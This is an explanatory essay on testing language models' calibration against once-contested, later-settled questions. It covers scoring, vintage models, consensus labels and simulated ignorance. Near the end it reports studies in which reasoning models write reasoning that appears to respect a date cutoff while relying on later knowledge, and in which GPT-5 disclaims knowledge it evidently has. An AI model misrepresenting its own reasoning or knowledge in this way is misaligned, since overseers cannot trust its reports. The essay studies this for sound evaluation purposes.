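# Testing AI confidence on questions that were once contested and later settled

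## What the test is and what it assumes

A language model is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to continue or answer a user's text. People now ask these models questions on which experts disagree, such as what dark matter consists of, whether insects feel pain, or how a court should rule on a new kind of case. The models usually give an answer, often confidently. It is hard to tell whether that confidence is justified, because nobody has the right answer to compare theirs with.

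One proposal is to test an AI model's confidence on old disputes that have since been settled. In 1930 geologists disagreed about whether continents move, and by the 1970s nearly all of them agreed that they do. A tester could ask a model that has only the evidence available in 1930 how confident it is that continents move, then score its answer against what geologists later concluded. A few hundred such answers, on different disputes, would make up a track record. The proposal assumes that if the model's confidence is well placed on settled disputes, that is some reason to rely on its confidence about current ones.

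A *contested question* is one on which informed people disagreed at a stated date. It becomes a *settled question* if the relevant community, court or public later broadly agrees on an answer. The test uses that answer as a *proxy ground truth*, a checkable stand-in for the true answer.

### How to score confidence

A *credence* is a degree of confidence expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.8 that continents move thinks it four times as likely that they do as that they don't. A tester can ask a model for its credence as a number, or measure the probability it assigns to the text of each candidate answer. The second method partly measures prose style as well as credence, which is a problem in historical work. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models represent the past, models trained mostly on recent text could do worse than random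 guessing on fill-in-the-blank questions, because the answers were long enough for style to affect their probability and modern-sounding answers could get higher probabilities than authentic period ones.

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that turn out to be right, measured over many answers. Suppose a model answers ten questions and states a confidence of 0.8 in each answer. If eight are right, the model is calibrated on that set. If only five are right, it was overconfident, and if all ten are right, it was underconfident.

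Two common scores put numbers on this. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. With $N$ answers, where $p_i$ is the credence in answer $i$ and $o_i$ is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

A lower score is better. In the example, each right answer scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ and each wrong one scores $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$, so eight right answers and two wrong ones average 0.16.

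*Expected calibration error* looks at calibration alone. The tester sorts the answers into bands of confidence (75 to 85 percent, say), takes the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

| Right answers out of ten, all at 80 percent | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
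|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The model that got everything right has a calibration error of 0.20, because its stated confidence was only 80 percent. It still has the best Brier score of the three, because the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. *Chronologic* sorts its models by Brier score for that reason.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A single wrong answer at 80 percent confidence proves nothing, because a perfectly calibrated model gets one in five wrong at that level. Ten answers don't prove much either, since such a model would get exactly eight right only about 30 percent of the time, and six or fewer about 12 percent. The typical chance deviation from 80 percent is 4 percentage points with 100 answers and 2 with 400. These figures assume that the answers are independent. Ten questions that all depend on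 whether one theory is true provide much less evidence than ten unrelated ones. Telling a model that is right 80 percent of the time from one that is right 75 percent of the time therefore takes several hundred unrelated questions, which would be hard to collect from old disputes.

A calibrated model can also be useless. Take 100 statements of which half are true. A model that gives every one of them a credence of 0.5 has merely repeated the *base rate*, the share of true statements in the whole set, and its calibration error is zero. Another model gives 0.9 to fifty statements, of which 45 are true, and 0.1 to the other fifty, of which 5 are true. Its calibration error is zero too, but it has sorted the true from the false fairly well. The Brier score does tell them apart (0.25 against 0.09), and a standard decomposition shows why. When every answer in a band carries the same credence,

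$$\text{Brier} = \text{squared calibration gap} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty},$$

where uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.25, and resolution is how far the share of true statements in each band departs from the base rate, squared and averaged. The model that repeats the base rate has a resolution of 0. For the other model it is $0.4^2 = 0.16$.

Averages can hide failures as well. Suppose a model gives twenty answers with 80 percent confidence, ten on physics and ten on law, and gets all the physics answers right but only six of the legal ones. Sixteen out of twenty is 80 percent, so the calibration error is zero. But the model was underconfident about physics and badly overconfident about law, and the overall score would mislead a user with a legal question. Applying a score from one group of questions to another carries the same risk.

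Both formulas need an outcome $o_i$ for every answer. A question that is still open has no outcome, and refining the scoring cannot supply one. This problem is familiar in work on using AI to improve human beliefs. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* calls for experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth where it is hard to verify. Testing on settled questions instead uses cases where the outcome has since become known.

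### From stock trading to old disputes

The method comes from finance and forecasting. *Backtesting* a forecaster means having it answer questions as of a past date, then scoring its answers against what happened later. *Backtesting with LLMs*, a blog post from FutureSearch, a company that builds automated forecasters, gives an example in which a trader's rule is that any company with a market value below ten times last year's earnings is underpriced. The trader uses historical data to list every company that met this condition at each past date, and calculates what holding their shares would have earned. According to FutureSearch, a rule that made money in the past rarely continues to do so. It may have fitted accidents of the old data, the trader may have misjudged the risks, or other traders may have noticed the same pattern and traded on it until it was no longer profitable. People who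 rely on backtests daily do not treat a good result as a guarantee of future returns.

Economists run similar tests. In *Macro Forecasting with LLMs*, Carriero et al. (2024) ran a "pseudo real-time" exercise on monthly economic data, forecasting up to twelve months ahead over 1985 to 2023. Only two of the five language-model-style forecasters could compete with a very simple benchmark that predicts each value from the one before it.

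A tester can try a purely statistical rule on past data by withholding the later rows of the table. This doesn't work with a human trader, because nobody can honestly say what they would have done in 2016 without knowing how the Brexit vote went. FutureSearch argues that language models are closer to the trader, because they cannot unlearn what they have absorbed. They do, however, have a *knowledge cutoff*, a date after which nothing in their training text should have been written. FutureSearch's main model at the time of writing, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had a cutoff of July 2025, so a tester who switched off its web access could still ask it who would win the New York mayoral election that November.

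That window is a few months wide, and going back further means using an older and weaker model. A few months is enough for an election, but a dispute in science or morals may take decades to settle. For disputes that took that long, the outcome is already in every current model's training data. Testers can therefore either tell a model trained on the outcome to answer as if the outcome were unknown, which is *simulated ignorance*, or use a *vintage model*, one trained only on text from before a chosen date.

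The term "vintage" comes from a short talk by Owain Evans, who directs Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley. Gizmodo's *Talkie Is a ‘Vintage LLM’ Trained on Pre-1930 Data* traces the term to that talk, and Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) credit Evans with it in *Introducing talkie*, which presents their own model of pre-1931 text. Evans refers to 2024 as the present in the transcript, which is undated. The talk appears on Evans's homepage by around September 2025, but not on an older copy with nothing later than August 2024. It most likely dates from late 2024, though early 2025 is possible. Models with a deliberate date limit are probably slightly older than the name, since *Time Machine GPT* (June 2024) introduced a series of them, partly for forecasting.

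In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans explicitly borrows backtesting from financial modelling. A model trained only on text up to 2019 would contain no information about the pandemic, so a tester could give it the early evidence and see how well it predicted the following months. A tester could also ask a model trained on text up to 1989 to reinvent the web or behavioural economics. The talk then discusses what Evans calls epistemic AI, which helps make people's beliefs more accurate and better calibrated. Training a model to imitate text does not train it to say true things, so a developer needs "gold standard" examples of good answers for both training and testing. Evans lists three sources for these examples: present-day people who judge the model's output, algorithms that judge it (such as a program that computes who has won a board game), and historical data, which is the vintage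 approach.

Evans says little about why historical data is better than the alternatives, but for contested questions the argument is easy to complete. The people who would judge a model's answer about insect pain are parties to the dispute, and they would tend to rate the answer higher if it agreed with them. An algorithm can't judge the answer either, because there are no rules that determine the right answer in the way that rules determine the winner of a board game. (Mathematics is a partial exception, since software can check a proof once somebody has one.) But at least some past disputes have been settled, so a model's answers to those questions can be checked against the outcome.

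Evans's examples in the talk come from forecasting and invention, where the outcome is mostly plain to see, such as whether infections rose in a given month. A dispute, however, ends when people agree, and people can agree on something false. Applying the method to old disputes therefore requires assuming that the agreed answer is correct, an assumption that forecasting an epidemic hardly needs.

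### The argument

Set out in full, the case for the test has three premises and a conclusion.

1. **Consensus.** The later consensus is a good enough stand-in for the truth.
2. **Ignorance.** The model did not know the outcome when it answered.
3. **Transfer.** The model's confidence is as reliable on open questions as it was on settled ones.

Therefore the model's score on settled questions shows how far to trust its confidence on open ones.

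The score measures calibration only if the consensus and ignorance assumptions both hold. For the score to be relevant to questions that are still open, the transfer assumption must hold too.

Errors in the later consensus can make a model look better or worse than it is. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 80 percent confidence and is right 80 percent of the time, but the consensus is wrong on one question in ten. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the tester will mark $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1$, or 74 percent, of the answers as right, and a perfectly calibrated model will look overconfident by six points. If the model tends to make the same mistakes as the consensus, the tester will count those mistakes as correct answers, and the model will look more accurate than it is. This is plausible for a model trained on earlier writing by the community that reached the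 consensus.

The test assumes that the model doesn't know how the questions were settled, and it is hard to notice when this assumption fails. *Temporal leakage* is information from after the test date reaching the model through training, documents it looks up or the wording of the question. Suppose a model claims 80 percent confidence throughout but, on the evidence of the time, would be right only 60 percent of the time. If leaked knowledge gives it the right answer to half the questions, it will be right on all of those and 60 percent of the rest, which is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6$, or 80 percent overall. A model that is overconfident by twenty points then looks perfectly calibrated. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes the general danger, usually called lookahead bias, as apparent foresight that is really memorised hindsight. The paper notes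 that efforts to prevent this bias have so far concentrated on finance.

A model's training data may include the outcome of a dispute even if the developer's stated cutoff is earlier. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) reports work by Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues showing that a model's stated cutoff often doesn't match its actual knowledge. *LLMLagBench* (2025) measures the real boundary roughly, using 1,713 questions about news events of the previous five years, chosen so that nobody could have answered them accurately before the press reported the events. It looks for the dates at which a model's accuracy changes sharply. This method finds where most of a model's knowledge stops, but it might miss a single sentence about how a particular dispute ended, which would be enough to spoil that question. Evans thinks a very low level of leakage is achievable but zero is not, even for a vintage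 model, because what people preserved from the past depends on what they later came to care about.

The transfer premise, or *transfer assumption*, is the one that nobody can check directly, because the questions it concerns have no answers yet. It also has to cover a change of model, since the test scores a vintage model and people with open questions will ask a current one. Evans's talk partly answers this by proposing to test approaches (ways of prompting a model, fine-tuning it and letting it look things up) more than any particular model, and a developer can apply the same approach to a newer system. The result then has to hold for a much more capable model as well as for a different kind of question. The gap in capability could be wide. In *Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters*, an article in the finance trade press, Jeff Shen of the asset manager BlackRock compares models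 simple enough to train and test date by date to a high-school student, whereas the largest models reach PhD-level expertise in some tasks. Simulated ignorance avoids this difficulty because the tester examines the model that people use, but it relies much more on the premise that the model did not know the answer.

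## When a question counts as settled, and whether consensus can stand in for truth

For each old dispute, a tester needs a date T when the question was still contested, a date U by which it was settled, and the agreed answer to use as the label. Historical records rarely contain any of these in a usable form, so the tester has to define them.

One workable definition uses $s(t)$, the share of people in the relevant community with a view on a proposition who accept it at date $t$. The proposition is *contested at T* if $s(T)$ lies between, say, 0.1 and 0.9. It is *settled by U* if $s(t)$ stays above 0.95, or below 0.05, from U onward. The cut-offs are a matter of choice, and a stricter one for settlement gives more reliable labels but fewer questions. The definition fits science best, because a court can settle a legal question by ruling on it, whatever lawyers think, and agreement on a moral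 question may not be much evidence of truth.

Whether a question is labeled settled can depend on which experts are counted. In March 2020 the World Health Organization announced as a fact that Covid was not airborne. According to Scientific American's *What Happens When an Entire Generation of Scientists Changes Its Mind*, this astounded specialists in air pollution, who knew that large particles of soot can travel for miles. The organization accepted in December 2021 that airborne transmission could occur in some places. In spring 2020, a tester who counted only the organization's infectious-disease experts might have recorded a settled "no", although the question was plainly contested once the air-pollution specialists were included.

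### Ways to measure agreement

The most direct method is to ask the experts. In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), the philosopher Peter Vickers proposes that a claim will last as long as science does if at least 95 percent of a large, international and diverse scientific community would describe it as a scientific fact. The results of such surveys depend heavily on wording. Coda Story describes a trial in which a question about the colour of grass started a philosophical discussion among the academics who received it. Some held that grass has an objective colour and others that there is only light of certain wavelengths, so the data were nearly worthless as a measure of agreement. Surveys also come too late for most of the disputes a tester would want to use, because the experts of the time, such as geologists in 1930, can no longer be polled.

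Textbooks from 1930 survive, but they tend to hide disputes. In Inside Science's *Scientific Consensus Is Almost Never Wrong — Almost* (2015), a columnist recalls taking Geology 101 at Emory University in the late 1950s. The course explained with complete assurance how continents formed and never mentioned Alfred Wegener, the main early advocate of continental drift. Within a decade, that section of the textbook had proved wrong. A tester who relied on it would have counted the question as settled and recorded the wrong answer.

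Counting the papers for and against a claim can also mislead, because papers often don't state a position. Skeptical Science's *Is the climate consensus 97%, 99.9%, or is plate tectonics a hoax?* reports a check of 331 papers from two geology journals. Only 29 percent of the abstracts endorsed plate tectonics, all of them implicitly, and the rest took no position. Geologists rarely assert what every reader accepts. So a low rate of endorsement can mean either that a question is closed or that few authors have studied it. Review articles help somewhat, because a reviewer has to judge which findings stand. McMahan and McFarland (2021) treat them as a way to see how tentative propositions become accepted knowledge. But each review is also one author's interpretation.

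A fourth method looks only at who cites whom. Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, treat the papers on a subject as a network linked by citations. Scientists mostly cite work they agree with, so two rival camps appear as two clusters. The usual measure of clustering is *modularity*, the share of citations that stay inside clusters minus the share expected if authors cited at random. With two camps of equal size, random citation would keep half the citations inside a camp. If 90 percent stay inside, modularity is 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4. If authors cite both camps without preference, it falls to 0. Shwed and Bearman take a sustained fall to a low level as the sign of consensus.

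Shwed and Bearman tried this method on claims now regarded as facts, such as that smoking causes cancer and coffee does not. According to The Conversation's *Exxon climate revelations are just part of a long history*, the method dates agreement that humans are warming the climate to the early 1990s, after which researchers moved on to narrower questions. The literature on smoking went back and forth for decades, which the article attributes to tobacco companies paying for biased but publishable research. If that is right, such funding can delay the date at which the method counts a question as settled without changing the evidence much.

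Citation analysis can also show that researchers agree more than people assume. During a 2013 Supreme Court hearing on same-sex marriage, Justice Scalia suggested that sociologists disagreed considerably about how children of same-sex couples fare. adams and Light (2015) analysed the citations in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes* and found a consensus on "no differences" that dated from early in the century. They add that consensus is not the same as correctness, because a consensus can change.

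Critics say citations are too crude for the purpose. Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, object that the method takes a lack of citations to imply disagreement, and they want to separate approving citations from hostile ones. Shwed and Bearman (2012), in *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, reply that this would require expert judgement, which the method was meant to avoid. I think both sides have a point, but the bigger limitation for a backtest is that modularity doesn't show which answer won, so somebody still has to read the papers to write the label.

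### Continental drift from 1912 to the early 1970s

Continental drift shows how much depends on these choices. Wegener, a German meteorologist, presented the idea in 1912 and set it out in a book in 1915. As Iseda recounts in *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, the evidence included matching coastlines and rock sequences on either side of the Atlantic, shared fossils, and traces of ancient ice sheets in places as far apart as Brazil, India and Australia. Wegener thought continents plough through the ocean floor, and suggested two forces that might push them, one directed away from the poles and one due to tides. Critics showed that both were far too weak.

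Continental drift was better received in Europe than in the United States. Oreskes argues in *Continental Drift* that American geologists were hostile to it because they distrusted theories that came before the evidence, and because they already had a successful model of how the crust floats that seemed to rule drift out. In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis explained the shared fossils by narrow land bridges that had since sunk, an idea that was widely accepted without independent evidence. In 1937 the South African Alexander du Toit published a long synthesis of the case for drift, but it made little impression in North America, and by the 1940s drift had few followers.

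New kinds of data reopened the question. In the 1950s British geophysicists used the magnetism preserved in old rocks to work out where those rocks had formed, and by the end of the decade the results favoured the view that continents move. Harry Hess proposed in 1960 that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, carrying the continents along. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews realised in 1963 that this could be tested. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, so a spreading sea floor should carry parallel magnetic stripes, symmetrical about the ridge. Lawrence Morley had the same idea independently, but two journals rejected his paper. In April 1966 geophysicists saw a survey profile from the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge with this symmetry. Researchers developed plate tectonics in 1967 and 1968, and by the early 1970s it was the unifying theory of the earth sciences.

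A tester can draw several questions from this history, and they get different labels.

| Question as of 1930 | Label today |
|---|---|
| Do continents move thousands of kilometres over geological time? | Yes |
| Did Africa and South America once form one landmass? | Yes |
| Do continents plough through the ocean floor? | No |
| Do convection currents in the mantle drive the motion? | Yes, broadly |
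| Was Wegener's theory right? | No single answer |

A careless tester would use the last question. Wegener was right that continents move but wrong about how. He was also somewhat off on timing, since he dated the breakup of the supercontinent to about 150 million years ago and geologists now say 175 million. A model that answered "no" in 1930 because the proposed forces were too weak would have had a good reason, and marking it wrong would only reflect how the question was worded. Questions about plate tectonics, the theory that succeeded Wegener's, also need to be split into separate claims. In *Plate tectonics at the threshold of middle age*, Van Andel (1984) thought that a growing number of ad hoc modifications cast doubt on plate tectonics as the final global theory, although serious doubt that continents move had ended years earlier.

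The date of settlement is also open to dispute. Iseda cites a history that places the American change of mind between the winter of 1966 and the spring of 1967. Yet according to Science News' *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance*, geologists were still split in April 1967 over whether the evidence amounted to proof. The early 1970s is a safer date, although a few geologists held out even then. A tester who asked only American geologists in 1950 would have thought the question was settled, with "no" as the answer. That is why the definition above requires agreement to last, but this is a weak safeguard because a tester today can't know how long present agreement will last.

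Suppose a model limited to the evidence of 1930 gives a credence of 0.2 that continents move. The outcome is 1, so its Brier score is $(0.2-1)^2 = 0.64$. A credence of 0.5 would have scored 0.25. Under the American label in 1950, the outcome would have been 0, and the same credence of 0.2 would have scored 0.04.

Historians disagree about whether the evidence supported a credence as low as 0.2. Feffer, in *Historic Dispute*, presents the case that the best and most widely accepted models of the Earth's structure ruled out large horizontal movements. Seismic waves seemed to show a solid, rigid interior. On the other side, Scandinavia was rising after losing its ice, which meant that the material underneath could flow, and the British geologist Arthur Holmes had proposed a mechanism, convection in the mantle, that geologists now accept in outline. Oreskes says the standard explanation, that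 drift failed because it lacked a mechanism, is false. On that reading, an unprejudiced reader of the literature might have gone well above 0.2. The Brier score doesn't measure which credence the evidence supported, because it compares a credence only with the outcome.

The difference matters less over many questions. If five unorthodox ideas each deserved a credence of 0.2, and one of them turned out to be true, a model that said 0.2 every time would have an average Brier score of $(0.64 + 4 \times 0.04)/5 = 0.16$, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 0.5. This result depends on including the four failures in the set, and people remember the famous reversals more easily.

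### Separate labels for questions and premises

The most developed protocol for this kind of labelling comes from astronomy. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tests systems that propose research questions about the atmospheres of planets around other stars. It checks what later astronomers did with those questions. A system may draw only on a frozen corpus of 2,512 papers from 2015 to 2020. Its questions are then frozen too, so that nobody can reword them in light of later results. For each question, a search program picks the eight closest abstracts from a separate corpus of 1,891 papers published from 2021 to 2026, and a language model judge reads them and assigns two labels.

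Each question gets two labels. One records whether the question was answered, partially addressed, posed by others but still open, or not addressed. The other records whether its premise is supported, refuted, weakened, still plausible, or not applicable. The labels are independent because the answer to a question can refute its premise. In 2017 two astronomers reported surprisingly little water vapour on the planet HD 209458 b. One frozen question was whether this was a real feature of the atmosphere or an artefact of the analysis. Three later analyses found a water abundance consistent with the Sun's, so the question was answered and its premise refuted. Separate labels would also help with the question "Was Wegener's theory right?"

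In the pilot, later papers discussed all ten questions from one system. They answered two, partially addressed seven, and left one open. Ten questions are too few to rank anything, so Mao ran a larger comparison with 125 questions from each of several generators and a corpus of 5,754 later papers.

| How the questions were generated | Engaged | Answered | Premise refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template applied to random papers | 73% | 11% | 0% |
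| Language model alone | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Conflicting findings, put into a template | 77% | 25% | 2.4% |
| Conflicting findings, phrased by a language model | 74% | 39% | 13% |

The last two generators start from a program that finds pairs of abstracts making opposite claims about the same object. The language model on its own generated broad questions about active topics, and only 5 percent of them named a specific object. Nearly everyone in the field touched on those questions, but hardly anyone resolved them. The share of the model's questions that were answered was about the same whether the later papers fell within its training period (14.7 percent) or after it (16.0 percent), so the score probably did not come from memory of the results.

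Labels also depended on the corpus. When Mao judged the ten pilot questions again with the larger set of later papers, four labels changed. Some questions couldn't be settled until the right equipment was available, so a question that stays open for decades may be no harder than one that closed in five years. Nobody could have tested predictions about carbon dioxide on the TRAPPIST-1 planets before the James Webb Space Telescope was operating, or sea-floor spreading before there were magnetic surveys of the ocean.

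Mao also checked whether different raters would assign the same labels. Two human raters, a non-expert who had built one of the tested systems and a commissioned professional team, labelled 90 items without knowing which system had produced them or what the models had said. Five language models labelled the same items. To compare raters the study uses *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

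$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two human raters agreed on 41 to 44 percent of items. With so few labels, chance would give roughly 30 percent agreement, so their kappa was about $(0.42 - 0.30)/(1 - 0.30)$, or 0.17, both for the question's fate and for its premise.

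The two frontier models in the study, from different companies, gave the same label on 67 of the 90 items, for a kappa of 0.60, but each agreed with the professional team at only 0.21. A developer who checked the labels by comparing one model with another, which is easy and common, would have thought them about three times as reliable as the comparison with the professional team suggests. Mao attributes the disagreement more to the label definitions than to the raters, and treats the absolute rates as dependent on who did the rating. The comparison between generators depended less on the judge. Across three judges, some differences disappeared because a judge gave every system zero, but none reversed.

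I would not apply the 0.17 to every settled question. Raters had to decide from abstracts alone whether recent work had "substantially" answered something, whereas nearly anyone would agree on the label for "do continents move?" But a tester who needs several hundred questions has to include less famous disputes. Their labels could easily be this uncertain, and agreement among models would not reveal it.

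The protocol also can't measure calibration, because it scores questions rather than credences, and no system states how likely it thinks a premise is. The frozen papers could support a calibration test, for instance by asking systems for the probability, as of 2020, that HD 209458 b really is short of water. Mao has frozen 200 new questions, dated 17 August 2026, to be scored against papers from 2027 to 2030.

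### The pessimistic induction

Even perfect agreement among raters only establishes what scientists came to believe. The best-known argument for doubting that those beliefs are true is the *pessimistic induction*, the argument that many successful theories of today are probably false because many successful theories of the past turned out to be. It goes back largely to the philosopher Larry Laudan, who in 1981 listed a dozen such past theories, including those of phlogiston (a substance thought to escape from burning things), caloric (a fluid thought to be heat) and the aether (a medium thought to carry light). Laudan guessed that for every successful past theory we still accept, there were about six whose central objects we no longer believe in. Most physicists were convinced that the aether had to exist when, as Scientific American recounts, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for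 its effects in 1887 with very sensitive equipment and found none. Many kept believing in it for years, until Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, won acceptance.

There is reason to think Laudan's ratio doesn't apply to the labels in a backtest, which would be worthless if it did. The labels are mostly narrow claims, and these often survive when the theory around them is rejected. The claim that continents move would survive if plate tectonics were replaced, much as tables of planetary positions outlasted the theory of crystal spheres.

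Ludwig Fahrbach gave a more general reply in 2011, based on the growth of science. Fahrbach argued that at least 80 percent of all scientific work dates from after 1950, and that practically all of our most successful theories have been stable since then. Laudan's examples come almost entirely from the small portion before 1950. The 80 percent figure is plausible, because if scientific output doubles every twenty years, seven-eighths of everything produced up to 2010 came after 1950. K. Brad Wray objected that with steady exponential growth most work is always recent, so scientists in 1950, or 1890, could have reassured themselves in the same way. This seems right to me as far as it goes, but it doesn't address Fahrbach's claim about stability, which has to be checked against the historical record.

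The history mostly supports Fahrbach, but there are exceptions. American geologists gave up fixed continents in the 1960s, well within Fahrbach's period. And until 1956 physicists assumed parity, the principle that the laws of nature are the same for left and right. Then Chen Ning Yang and Tsung-Dao Lee noticed that nobody had checked it for the weak nuclear force, and the first experiment to do so showed that it failed there. Fahrbach can answer that fixed continents were never among the most successful theories, and that parity still holds for the other forces. Scientific American adds that complete reversals happen mainly in young fields with few researchers and where there is political pressure for a definite answer, and that parity was arguably the last sweeping reversal in particle physics.

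Vickers defends consensus by its breadth, arguing that no scientific claim that met the 95 percent criterion in a large, international and diverse community has ever been overturned. Fixed continents would probably fail the criterion, since most South African geologists and some Europeans backed drift. Parity is a harder case, because physicists in 1955 were numerous and international, and they were stunned when it was overturned. We don't know whether 95 percent of them would have called parity a fact, rather than an assumption they had never thought to question, because nobody asked. Defenders of the criterion risk deciding after each reversal that the old community can't have been diverse enough.

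Even if 300 independent claims had met the criterion and none had later been overturned, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1 percent (the usual upper bound is three divided by the number of cases). Alai, in *Second level evidence for future-proof science*, doubts that we can draw an exact line between settled and unsettled claims. Alai thinks we hold some completely true beliefs, but that we often learn only in hindsight which parts of a successful theory were essential to its success.

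Another safeguard would be to accept only a consensus that formed in the right way. The philosopher Miriam Solomon proposed such a standard, with plate tectonics as the model case. In *The Devil is in the (historical) details*, Oreskes objects that arguably no theory in the history of science has met it, including plate tectonics. If so, requiring it would leave a tester with no questions to use.

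I think the pessimistic induction is a serious objection to treating whole theories as true, but a fairly weak one to labels for narrow, well-tested claims. Some labels will still be wrong, and we can work out how much damage they do.

### What wrong labels do to the score

Let $a$ be the share of yes-or-no questions that a model really gets right, and $e$ the share of labels that are wrong. The tester marks an answer as right in two cases: the model is right and so is the label, or both are wrong and therefore match. If the two kinds of error are independent,

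$$\text{observed accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

With $a = 0.80$ and $e = 0.05$ this is $0.76 + 0.01$, or 0.77, so a perfectly calibrated model looks overconfident by three points, against six in the earlier example with one label in ten wrong. (The $e$ of 0.05 is an assumption for illustration. It has nothing to do with the 5 percent of dissenters that Vickers's threshold allows, who may be mistaken themselves.)

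The loss is $e(2a-1)$, so it grows with confidence. Answers at 50 percent are unaffected. At 99 percent, the observed accuracy falls to about 94 percent, and even perfect knowledge couldn't raise it above 95. A tester therefore can't use such a set to check whether a model is right to be nearly certain, which is often what users most want to know. The tester could correct for the wrong labels by computing $(\text{observed} - e)/(1-2e)$, here $0.72/0.90 = 0.80$, but only if $e$ were known. Anyone who knew which labels were wrong would fix them instead, and estimates of $e$ depend on the same disputed history.

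Independence is the doubtful assumption, since the model may share the consensus's mistakes. Let $c$ be the share of wrongly labelled questions on which the model makes the same mistake as the label. Then

$$\text{observed accuracy} = a + (2c-1)e.$$

| Share of the consensus's mistakes the model repeats | Observed accuracy, true accuracy 80%, 5% of labels wrong |
|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 77% |
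| 50% | 80% |
| 100% | 85% |

In the bottom row, a model whose stated confidence is 85 percent gets a perfect calibration score even though it is right only 80 percent of the time. Adding questions would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number, because the error is in the labels.

Both $e$ and $c$ are likely to vary by field. In a model by the economists Akerlof and Michaillat, the fields at risk of being taken over by false paradigms are those where tenure decisions have low *power*, a term from statistics, where a test has low power if it seldom rejects a false hypothesis. The power of a tenure decision depends on the field's norms for promotion and on the evidence available for applying them. Labels from a low-power field deserve less trust, even if its experts are as unanimous as those in other fields. A tester can at least report the fields separately and recompute the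 score without the labels that look least secure. It would also be sensible to have people write the labels, because labels written by language models may contain the same mistakes that the tested model makes. Models agreed strongly with each other in Mao's study, which suggests that using a different company's model would not be enough to prevent this.

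## Asking a present-day model to ignore what it knows

Simulated ignorance is the easiest way to run the test because it only takes an extra sentence in the prompt, such as an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1930. Researchers don't have to train a new model, and they can immediately use any dispute on record.

All of this depends on the model being able to ignore what it knows about the outcome when told to. The outcome can still affect the model's answer through its *weights* (the billions of numbers that training adjusts, which hold what the model has learned), a search engine, a page edited later, or the question itself.

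### Knowledge in the weights

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this instruction on nine models, using 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, which was before any of the outcomes. 201 of the questions had resolved before all nine models' knowledge cutoffs, so every model had probably seen the answers in training. The other 276 resolved after all nine cutoffs, so no model could have seen the answers. If the instruction worked, the models would do no better on the earlier questions than on the later ones.

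Without the instruction, the models did much better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, with average Brier scores of about 0.11 and 0.24. Answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. The instruction closed only 48 percent of the gap. It closed 91 percent for business questions but 33 percent for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage that models learn the outcomes more thoroughly. If so, the instruction should also work less well on famous scientific disputes, such as whether continents move, because textbooks widely cover their outcomes.

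Reading a model's reasoning rarely reveals the problem. *Reasoning models*, which developers train to write out their working before answering, had larger remaining gaps than the other models. The gaps were 0.086 against 0.064 when the models were asked for a direct answer, and 0.097 against 0.067 when they were asked to reason step by step. Yet 98.8 percent of the reasoning models' written reasoning mentioned nothing after the stated date. Li and colleagues suspect that training rewards these models both for appearing to follow instructions in their reasoning and for answering correctly, so they learn to write acceptable reasoning that leads to an answer they already have. This explanation is a guess, and the study included only three reasoning models.

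Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a starker result with economic facts in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*. They gave models multiple-choice questions about past inflation, share prices and interest rates. Each possible value appeared in two answer options, once as a claim to know the outcome already and once as a prediction. Telling GPT-5 to answer as of a date just before the event cut its claims of prior knowledge from 39 percent of answers to 1 percent, but its accuracy hardly changed. Asking the model what it knows was no more reliable, because GPT-5 picked the right value for 61 percent of the facts it had claimed not to know, compared with about 27 percent expected from guessing. A tester who discarded only the questions whose answers a model said it knew would therefore keep many whose answers it did know.

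Asking a model to ignore what it knows is especially awkward in a test of calibration. If the model answered every question correctly but followed the instruction by stating 70 percent confidence, the tester would conclude that it was underconfident by 30 points. If it stated 99 percent, it would look almost perfectly calibrated. Either way, the score would depend on how the model pretends to be uncertain, which may have little to do with how it judges evidence when it really is uncertain.

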